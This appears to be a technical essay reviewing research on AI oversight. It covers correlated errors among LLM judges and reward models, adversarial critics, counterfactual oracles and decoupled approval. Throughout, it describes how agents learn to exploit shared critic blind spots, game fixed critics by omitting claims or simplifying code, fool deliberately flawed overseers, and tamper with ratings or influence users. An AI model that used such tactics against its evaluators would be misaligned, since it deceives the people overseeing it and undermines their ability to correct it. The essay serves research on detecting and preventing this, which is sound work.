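These correlations are averages over ordinary outputs, but an agent under training gains most from the rare outputs that fool every critic. Suppose the two critics' errors are independent except on the earlier one-in-10,000 exploit, which both score at 10 despite its true quality of 0. The exploit is so rare that it raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to only about 0.01. A developer who measured the correlation on 1,000 outputs would have a 90% chance of never seeing the exploit.

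With 100 candidate outputs, the second critic still provides nearly its full benefit, and the selected output's expected quality is 2.03. With 100,000, the candidates almost certainly include the exploit. It scores 10, while the best ordinary output scores about 5.4 on average, so the exploit is selected and the expected quality is 0, the same as with one critic. Wong and colleagues' coding runs showed that adding a critic held out of training may not help either.

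All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Looking for disagreement among critics will not reveal errors they all share. Suppose every critic gives an answer a score of 3. The answer may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 0 and every critic may have overrated it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the cases. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this. To detect a shared error, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a known answer, or an assumption about how the critics' errors behave.

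### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models in pairs on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, looking only at the questions both models got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among those at random would agree a third of the time, but the pairs agreed about 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, most questions had ten options. Pairs drawn from its 349 models gave the same wrong answer on 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance.

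Models from the same company agreed more often, but a model from another company may still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for developers, because the obvious critic for a strong agent is another strong model. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, but that is unlikely to explain so large an effect.

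Shared errors also distort grading, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

The same pattern appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. However, the panel of judges in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members.

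### Models as judges of their own work

Multiple-choice answers show that models share errors, but they don't show how often a critic accepts an agent's wrong answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models and nine sets of problems, including sudoku, mathematics and science questions. One model solved each problem, and then the same model or another judged whether the solution was correct.

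They measured a critic's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's own accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the critic accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 22 points. If the critic accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 6 points.

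For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families in the study, the gain was largest when the solver and critic came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of 12 models' solutions. The more a critic's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted, both within and across families.

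Similarity may be only one reason that self-checking achieved so little. Qwen3 models already rechecked their work in 96% of solutions, and DeepSeek models in 73%, which left less for another check to find. Older models that rechecked their work in only 1–2% of solutions did gain something from judging themselves. Critics also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

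*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more lenient towards their own errors than towards other models' errors. Six models that can process both images and text answered questions about medical images, and then each judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for each critic's overall leniency and for how easily critics accepted each model's errors, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the critic had produced it. A critic that accepts 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept 78% to 93% of its own.

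Starting a fresh session therefore did not make these critics' errors independent, and neither did hiding the proposed answer. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

A narrower question worked better in another test, where the model named a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for it in a new session that showed neither answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones, so even the same model can provide a partly independent check if it has to look for something specific. The models were small and accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones, so the 71.0% figure is probably too high for other kinds of work.

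A model's preference for its own answer is often justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, without showing which model wrote which. They used tasks with known solutions and looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. On competition mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. The 86% matters more for a critic, whose job is to catch those few errors. Models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned longer before giving a verdict.

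### Song's experiment with planted errors

Reviewing a longer piece of work is harder than judging one answer, because the reviewer has to find the faults first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. According to Song's logs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 artifacts. Opus and three models from other companies reviewed them under ten conditions, with three reviews of each artifact per condition, or 900 sessions in total. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

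One review by Opus in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two Opus reviews in fresh sessions matched 64, or 42.7%. The confidence interval for the 14-point difference runs from 6.7 to 22.0 points. This was one of the better mixed pairs, but even the worst mixed pair matched 44.7%, slightly more than the best pair of Opus reviews.

The two models were still not independent. Opus matched 56 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common, for a combined total of 85. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have had only about 24 in common and matched about 96 in total.

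The experiment does not establish that using a *different* model caused the improvement. On the 29 artifacts where no session failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a gap that could easily be chance. Song cautions that the results do not separate the effect of a reviewer's capability from the effect of its being different from the model that wrote the artifact. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Using a different model was not enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had a recall of only 20.0% to 23.9%, compared with 27.1% for Opus in a fresh session.

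A fresh session made little difference by itself. Opus had a recall of 28.3% and a precision of 26.2% in the session where it had written the artifact, compared with 27.1% and 31.5% in a fresh one. Song found no significant difference in a score that combines recall and precision. The comparison is imperfect because only the reviewer in the original session could see the request behind the artifact. Of the errors that Opus found in either kind of session, it found about 60% in both. The overlap between Opus and the other companies' models was only 37% to 46%. This suggests that changing the model affected which errors the reviewer found more than changing the session did.

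The records for Opus are the weakest part of the study. The 360 Opus sessions have no raw model output, only files written by the session that ran the experiment. Song excluded one run of 30 same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The remaining Opus records, including those behind the 42.7% figure, are unverified. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to the other models.

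The matching program may have added to the gap. It looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed correct findings. It could also credit a review for pointing to the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a capable second model finds additional faults, but the size of the benefit and the computation it requires are uncertain. Song compared equal numbers of reviews and recorded the amount of text processed only for the Gemini models.

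### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers had already tried combining critics in the reward itself by using several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores.

Suppose one of two critics gives the earlier exploit 10 and the other gives it 0. The mean is 5, enough to beat the best of 10,000 ordinary outputs, which scores about 4.7 on average. Taking the minimum would give the exploit 0 and stop it from winning, as would a large enough penalty for disagreement. But if both critics give it 10, it scores 10 under all three rules.

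Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In one summarisation test, outputs selected by the mean score of an ensemble that varied in pretraining beat the original model's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. The rule for combining the scores mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

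Some flaws survived because every reward model in the ensemble had them. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the agent's outputs so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, which makes their agreement look like confidence.

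Later work explains why a larger ensemble does not fix this. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of n reward models grows, the true reward from optimising against its mean approaches the true reward from optimising against the reward signal its members share on average, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The ensemble therefore approaches the ideal result if that shared signal is correct, but approaches the result of optimising for a bias if the signal is biased.

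In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The panel overrated its chosen answers less than single judges did and picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. Combining the judges' scores by taking the minimum or applying an uncertainty penalty did not do measurably better than taking the mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the comparison could have missed real differences between these methods.

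With longer training, an agent can still learn to exploit a varied panel of evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and rewarded it according to the probability its evaluators assigned to each answer being correct. The four evaluators came from different model families, and one was the agent itself. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the agent had learned a style of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

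Three of those evaluators stayed fixed throughout and gained nothing from the agent's success, so separate incentives did not prevent the hacking. In a shorter experiment with a single evaluator, replacing the agent's current version with a frozen copy as the judge also made little difference. That comparison is only a weak test of incentives, because training never directly rewarded either judge for its verdicts.

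A small amount of outside evidence helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. But school mathematics has answers that are easy to check, and another model may be a poor substitute where no such answers exist. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference judges that they had kept out of their panels. The judges' rankings agreed moderately on mathematics problems (correlation 0.42) but tended to conflict on open-ended prompts (−0.21).

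## Training a critic to find the agent's failures

A fixed critic loses accuracy as the agent learns which faults the critic misses. A developer can train the critic too, but it then needs correct verdicts to learn from. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets those verdicts from a validator, a tool or procedure that settles whether one specific objection is correct. In RLAC (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), the agent writes something and the critic names one requirement it expects the work to fail. The validator checks only that requirement. If the objection is correct, the critic earns 1 and the agent 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

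### From every requirement to the worst one

An eight-sentence biography makes about 30 separate factual claims, and a program may have to handle more inputs than anyone could list. Let R(a, c) be 1 if output a meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. When an output meets every requirement, the product of all its R values is 1, and a single failure makes the product 0. The same is true of the smallest R value, so

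product of R(a, c) over all c = minimum of R(a, c) over all c

Meeting every requirement is therefore the same as passing the worst one. This does not yet save any work, because finding the minimum could still mean checking the whole list. RLAC hands that search to the critic, which turns the problem into

maximum over agents of the minimum over critics of the expected value of R(a, c)

where the agent writes a, and the critic reads it and picks c. No critic can push the expected value below the smallest R. A critic reaches the smallest R if it names a failed requirement whenever one exists. Against such a critic, the agent's expected reward is simply the probability that its output has no faults.

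This is a stricter target than average accuracy. A biography with 29 true claims and one false one is 97% accurate, but a perfect critic would find the false claim and the biography would score 0, the same as one in which every claim is false. The rule is less strict in practice because real critics miss some errors, and a biography with a single error is more likely to escape detection than one with many.

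### One round on a biography

Suppose the agent has to write an eight-sentence biography of Marie Curie. As in the biography experiments, it writes ten drafts, and the critic makes four objections to each. Draft A says Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. The correct year is 1911, and everything else in the draft is true.

Each objection consists of a reason, a sentence number and the suspect claim in at most eight words. The critic makes four objections to draft A. One disputes the date, two dispute true claims, and one disputes a claim the draft never made. The validator first checks that each claim appears in the numbered sentence, which eliminates the invented one. Without this step, the critic could earn reward by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the draft. The validator then compares the other three claims with Wikipedia and finds that only the date is false.

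Draft A has failed a check, so it becomes a negative example. Draft B gives the year as 1911 and survives all four objections, so it becomes a positive example. The agent learns from the pair by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the agent to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − log(π(A)/π₀(A))])

Here π is the probability the agent assigns to a draft, π₀ is the probability a reference copy of the agent assigns to it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as draft B becomes more likely relative to draft A. The critic learns from draft A in the same way, with the objection to the date as the positive example and the other three objections as negatives.

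If all four objections miss the date, draft A also becomes a positive example. This is a problem early in training, when the critic is poor, and accuracy fell slightly before it began to rise. In one biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic disputed the statement that Wadud is a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic instead disputed the claim that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, because the prayer took place in a church hall.

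### Accuracy and cost

Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim in every draft, and with ArmoRM, a fixed reward model. These are the results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies. Factual precision is the share of a biography's claims that are correct.

| Training method | Correct claims | False claims | Factual precision | Validator calls |
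|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer validator calls than checking every claim. It made four checks per draft instead of about 30, which alone would have cut calls by a factor of 7.5, but it needed more rounds of training. For four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 claims, it used 4.4 times fewer calls. The advantage therefore grows with the length of the work, because the number of objections stays the same while the number of claims rises.

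The reduction in calls is better established than the gain in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 for each. The gap of 0.022 for Qwen3-8B is not much larger than that variation. RLAC also scored higher on medical topics, 0.955 against 0.945, with 6.8 times fewer calls. However, FactScore, the tool that checks claims against Wikipedia, was both the validator during training and the measure of success afterwards. If the agent learned to write false claims that FactScore accepts, the results would count them as correct.

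In coding tasks, the critic objects by proposing a test that it expects the program to fail. One task asked for a function that resizes a drawing canvas, and the agent's program returned a blank canvas of the new size. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, which could not reveal the bug. The trained critic proposed resizing a canvas with a drawing on it, which exposed the bug.

The validator needs the right output for each proposed test, but the dataset has no reference solutions. Wu and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write some, kept the ones that passed the dataset's own tests, and counted a fault whenever the agent's program and the reference solution gave different outputs. An agent that makes the same mistake as the reference solution would pass. This risk seemed serious because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was also one of the two agents, but using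 solutions from GPT-4o gave almost the same results.

RLAC raised that agent's average score over several coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on the dataset's fixed tests raised it to 55.9, and training against a reward model raised it to 55.3. RLAC used 2,000 problems, against about 22,000 for the other methods, and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Tests take little compute to run, so the reduction matters less here than in biographies. The critic's main advantage in coding is its ability to propose tests that nobody thought to include in the dataset.

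### Trained and fixed critics

Wu and colleagues tested whether training the critic mattered by freezing it and training only the agent. They also tried replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones. The results are for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
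| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Training with the fixed critic produced slightly higher factual precision. Wu and colleagues regard this as gaming, because the agent achieved it partly by saying less. It made about 22 claims per biography, down from 32 before training, and the number of correct claims fell. With the trained critic, it made about 26 claims, and the number of correct claims rose. The validator can only check claims that the agent makes, so omissions never count as faults. Whether this is gaming depends on the developer's goal, since a developer who cared only about avoiding errors would prefer the model trained with the fixed critic.

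The critics' success rates give clearer evidence that the agent had learned to get past the fixed critic. Late in training, about 19% of the fixed critic's objections were right, compared with about 40% of the trained critic's. Some decline in these rates is inevitable as the agent makes fewer errors. But about 18% of the claims in both agents' final biographies were false, so a critic that picked claims at random would have been right almost as often as the fixed critic.

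The pattern in coding was similar. Over three rounds, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The fixed critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the agent passed them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. But training the critic had only a small effect on the agent's ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the agent solved 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of two problems.

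### What the guarantee rests on

The derivation assumes that the critic can find the worst fault and that the validator is sound, meaning that its verdicts are correct. To see what happens when neither is perfect, suppose the critic names a real fault in a faulty output with probability q. The validator upholds a correct objection with probability v and an incorrect one with probability f. A flawless output then earns 1 − f on average, and a faulty one earns 1 − qv − (1 − q)f. The difference is

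advantage of a flawless output = q(v − f)

If the critic finds the fault 70% of the time, and the validator upholds 95% of correct objections and 5% of incorrect ones, flawless work has an advantage of 0.63, compared with an ideal of 1. If the verdicts are random, the validator upholds correct and incorrect objections at the same rate, so the advantage is zero however good the critic is. This is consistent with the run that used random verdicts, where the agent ended up slightly worse than before training.

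Like a fixed monitor, the critic may miss some kinds of fault, such as invented quotations, far more often than others. Retraining the critic can close this gap only if it sometimes objects to a quotation and earns a reward for doing so. Otherwise, its training contains no rewarded examples of that objection, and the agent can keep inventing quotations.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows how much the true reward from a search can depend on whether the verifier's verdicts are sound. In one experiment, a search procedure made small changes to programs for 250 steps, always moving to the version that a verifier scored highest. The true reward reached 0.869 with a sound verifier but stalled at 0.178 with a fixed, learned one. When the learned verifier was retrained every 25 steps on the results of running the programs, the true reward reached 0.297 and was still rising at the end. By then,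 retraining had closed only about a sixth of the gap between the fixed verifier and the sound one.

Many tasks, such as judging whether an essay is moving or a speaker is being sarcastic, have no sound validator. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, tried RLAC on four such tasks, using a frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter agent as the validator. Scores rose by 1.5 points on inferring people's intentions, 2.3 on recognising sentiment and 10.6 on following a user's preferences, but fell by 1.2 on recognising humour. The method can therefore help without a sound validator, but it no longer carries a guarantee.

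Ong and colleagues got better results from the same frozen model by asking it narrower questions. For each pair of answers from the agent, the model writes several tests of observable evidence, such as whether a speaker's tone matches the words "Nice job". It then checks each test against the recording. The answer with the most evidence for it, after subtracting the evidence against it, earns the reward. This improved performance on all four tasks by 3.2 to 30.7 points. Using 12 tests instead of one raised the share of correct verdicts on sentiment from 54% to 69%. But when 40–60% or more of the tests pointed to the wrong answer, the combined verdict became much less reliable. Ong and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own judgements in this way may entrench its biases.

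### Rewarding a critique for the improvement it causes

A developer without a validator can judge an objection by what happens when the agent acts on it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) train a critic this way for creative writing and research reports. The critic comments on the agent's draft, and the agent then revises it.

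They first showed that a critique can look good without being useful. When a 32-billion-parameter critic replaced an 8-billion-parameter one, a language-model judge rated the critiques higher, but the agent, an 8-billion-parameter model in both cases, followed them less closely. In one case, the smaller critic suggested adding a rival to a martial-arts story and expanding the mentor's role, and the agent did both. The larger critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, but the agent made only isolated parts of the change.

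Rewarding the critic whenever the revision beats the draft has a different weakness, since the agent might have improved the draft without the critique. Kim and colleagues therefore use a reward called TAIScore. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the agent followed it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the instruction. It then gives a final score from 1 to 10, with instructions to score low if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

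The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, the agent revises the draft once for each, and training reinforces the critiques that score above the group's average. Any improvement the agent would have made regardless of the critique tends to raise all four scores, and so cancels out. A judge that does not see the critiques then picks the better revisions, and the agent learns by DPO to prefer these to its original drafts. Training alternates between the critic and the agent for three rounds.

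Kim and colleagues measured how much the critiques contributed by having an untrained agent revise the same drafts with different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a benchmark scored by a model.

| Feedback given to the agent | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A TAIScore-trained critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
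| A TAIScore-trained critique of this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the 2.78-point improvement would have happened without any critique. The other 1.8 points came from critiques specific to the draft. A critique written for a different draft gave worse results than no critique, so the benefit did not come from the style of the feedback or from just having feedback to respond to.

After training, the agent's first drafts scored 75.96 with a TAIScore-trained critic and 76.72 when the critic and agent trained in alternation. They scored 75.63 with a critic rewarded for any improvement in the revision, and 75.18 with one rewarded for critiques that looked good. Most of the gain therefore came from training on critiqued revisions, and less came from the choice of reward. The reported variation of about 0.1 points comes from generating new outputs with the same trained model, so it does not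 measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated. On 50 prompts, a majority of three human annotators preferred the alternating method to single-stage training with a TAIScore critic 36 times, and preferred the single-stage version 5 times.

TAIScore relies on one language model's judgment of cause and effect. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same revisions as a check, the two judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that both could rank. The rankings are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but the two judges could share the same errors. The incentives also differ from those in RLAC, where the critic gains only when the agent loses. Here both gain when the judge scores the revision highly, so if both learn to produce changes that the judge overrates, neither has an incentive to expose them.

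Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, acknowledge this problem in their own method, ECHO, which applies a similar idea to agents that shop online, search for information or carry out simulated experiments. The critic's reward depends on the task score before and after a second attempt. If s₀ is the first score and s₁ the second, both between 0 and 1, then

critic's reward = ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁))

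The critic earns 0.05 for raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 but 0.29 for raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, because the last few errors are usually the hardest to find. Freezing the critic lowered the results in all four environments. The 4-billion-parameter agent's score on simulated experiments fell from 82.9 to 68.6, below the 79.1 it reached when trained without a critic, so outdated advice can be worse than none. Li and colleagues note that if the task score itself is wrong, the critic and the agent will both learn to exploit the error.

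### Rewarding a model for fooling a flawed overseer

An agent's overseer is the person or system whose judgement is meant to guide it. If the agent has not found a flaw in its overseer, it may not have searched hard enough, so one way to test an oversight method is to reward the agent for finding flaws. Researchers did this with a small language model, Llama 2 7B, in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A program then guesses the words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed.

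The overseer is another program that estimates the score by comparing words. The researchers deliberately made it either negligent, so that it ignores two of the four bad words, or biased, so that it counts them but halves their similarity to the clue. The training reward is the flawed overseer's score plus a bonus that grows with the gap between that score and the score from an overseer without flaws. The bonus is zero when the two scores match, so the agent earns it only by fooling the flawed overseer.

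In the version with a critic, the agent also lists the good words it expects to win with its clue. The critic, a second model, learns to object that some bad word will come up before one of them. The overseer no longer searches for problems and only decides whether any of three objections is correct, much like the validator in RLAC.

| Oversight | Flaw | True score without the bonus | True score with the bonus |
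|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Overseer alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Overseer alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Overseer with critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Overseer with critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

With the negligent overseer alone, the bonus cut the true score by more than a third, but the overseer's own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, too little to reveal the drop. The critic almost completely prevented this drop by pointing out bad words that the overseer would have ignored. The critic could not correct an overseer's bias, because a biased overseer misjudges the comparison even when the critic points to the right word.

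The language model did only slightly worse with the bonus when a critic assisted the biased overseer, but this may reflect how weakly the model searched for exploits. When the researchers instead sampled several clues and kept the one with the highest reward, the true score with the bonus under the biased overseer fell to 1.16, with or without a critic. A critic can thus make up for an overseer that doesn't look everywhere, but a stronger optimiser can still exploit an overseer that judges wrongly.

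The critic also reduced the overseer's work from about nine comparisons per clue to just over two. However, the researchers had to train a second model and run twice as many training steps. With a flawless overseer, the agent did worse with the critic (2.95) than without it (3.29).

The game is unusually favourable to critics. The researchers wrote the flaws, and the rules ensure that a critic can make up for negligence. The best objection also names the word that determines the true score, so a good critic never misleads a sound overseer. On real tasks, a critic may object to correct work with a plausible argument that the overseer cannot easily refute. Only the agent received the bonus for fooling the overseer, so the experiment did not test a critic that was also trying to mislead the overseer.

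Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use a similar contest to build a detector. They train one model to exploit a frozen reward model, while an auditor learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. When they train the actual agent, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious answers. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. Hacking transferred too. A model trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy.

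## Collecting feedback on actions the agent did not take

A critic's verdict is useful only if it reaches the training algorithm unaltered. Suppose a user rates an AI assistant from 0 to 10 after each task, and the assistant can edit the file that stores the ratings. If honest work gets an average rating of 6 and editing the file gets a 10, training makes editing more likely. Rating more carefully would not prevent this, because the assistant edits the file after the user rates the task. The assistant might also influence the user, for example by encouraging them to give high ratings habitually. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues call both of these tampering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

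A developer can avoid rewarding tampering by collecting feedback that the agent's action could not have affected. This means scoring a question-answering system's answer only when nobody has read it, and asking about an action other than the one carried out when the system takes actions.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An oracle is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions, but its answers can still change the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate this with forecasts of company profits. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If investors and customers read a forecast of o, the profit becomes

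profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o

A published forecast of 6 raises the profit to 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. An oracle that learned from its published forecasts would do best by answering 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would come true only because people believed it. A forecast of collapse could come true in the same way, by frightening off a company's investors.

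Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the counterfactual oracle. In a small, random share of episodes, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automated scorer waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and gives a reward. In all other episodes people read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward of 0 whatever happens next. If F is the outcome, and I is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, then

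reward = I × S(F, o)

Here S is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². If the system hides 1% of answers, the oracle's expected reward is 1% of its expected score in the hidden episodes, and the effects of published answers don't change that reward. When hidden, a forecast of 6 would score 0 and a forecast of 10.5 would score −20.25, so the oracle does best by answering 6.

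Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero in episodes where the forecast was hidden, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits. People who want warning of a disaster they could prevent need to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Such a forecast is less useful to an investor who wants to know what the profit will be.

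### Whether the scorer is out of reach

The argument holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scorer. In a forum discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter objects that this only moves the problem to the scorer, which a highly capable oracle might find a way to influence. People could not check the hidden answers for such attempts, because the design depends on their not looking.

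One reply is to make the scorer very simple. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* proposes that the system lock the oracle's answer away, obtain the correct value without using it, and then only calculate the distance between the two. This leaves much less to attack than a human rater does. But the scorer is still a physical system, as the researcher Alex Turner points out in the comments. A model that tries to be accurate and a model that tries to make the scorer print a low error behave identically until tampering becomes possible, so we can't tell them apart by their training results. The simple scorer seems adequate for a modest forecasting model whose answers are single numbers, but nobody has shown that it would resist tampering by the arbitrarily intelligent oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind.

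The design also limits what people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even in the episodes where nobody sees the answer, or the scorer has nothing to compare the answer with. People also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Separate companies with their own oracles could create this problem by accident. Learning is also slow, because an oracle with 1% of its answers hidden learns from one episode in 100. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

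### Decoupled approval, step by step

Hiding an agent's actions from the world would make them pointless, so Uesato and colleagues separate action and feedback differently. Their method uses approval, an overseer's rating of an action, given as a reward in place of its later result. The agent could simply wait for the overseer to rate each proposed action before carrying it out, which would stop the action from affecting its own rating. But the agent would then have to stop at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait:

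1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy, to carry out.
3. It independently draws an action k from the same policy, to ask about. By chance, this may be the same action.
4. It carries out a. The overseer rates k, and the agent receives that rating plus any corruption that a has caused.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the probability of k according to the rating received. It makes no update for a.

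The adjustment in the last step is

change in θ = α × (rating received) × ∇log π(k | s)

where θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, π(k | s) is the probability of k in state s, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. Ordinary approval uses the same formula but always asks about the action it carried out, so that k = a.

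### Why the corruption cancels

Let δ(s, k) be the overseer's real rating of k, and let c be the amount that a adds to it. Leaving out α, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last term is a product of two averages because c depends on a, and the agent drew k independently of a. The second of those averages is always zero:

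E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

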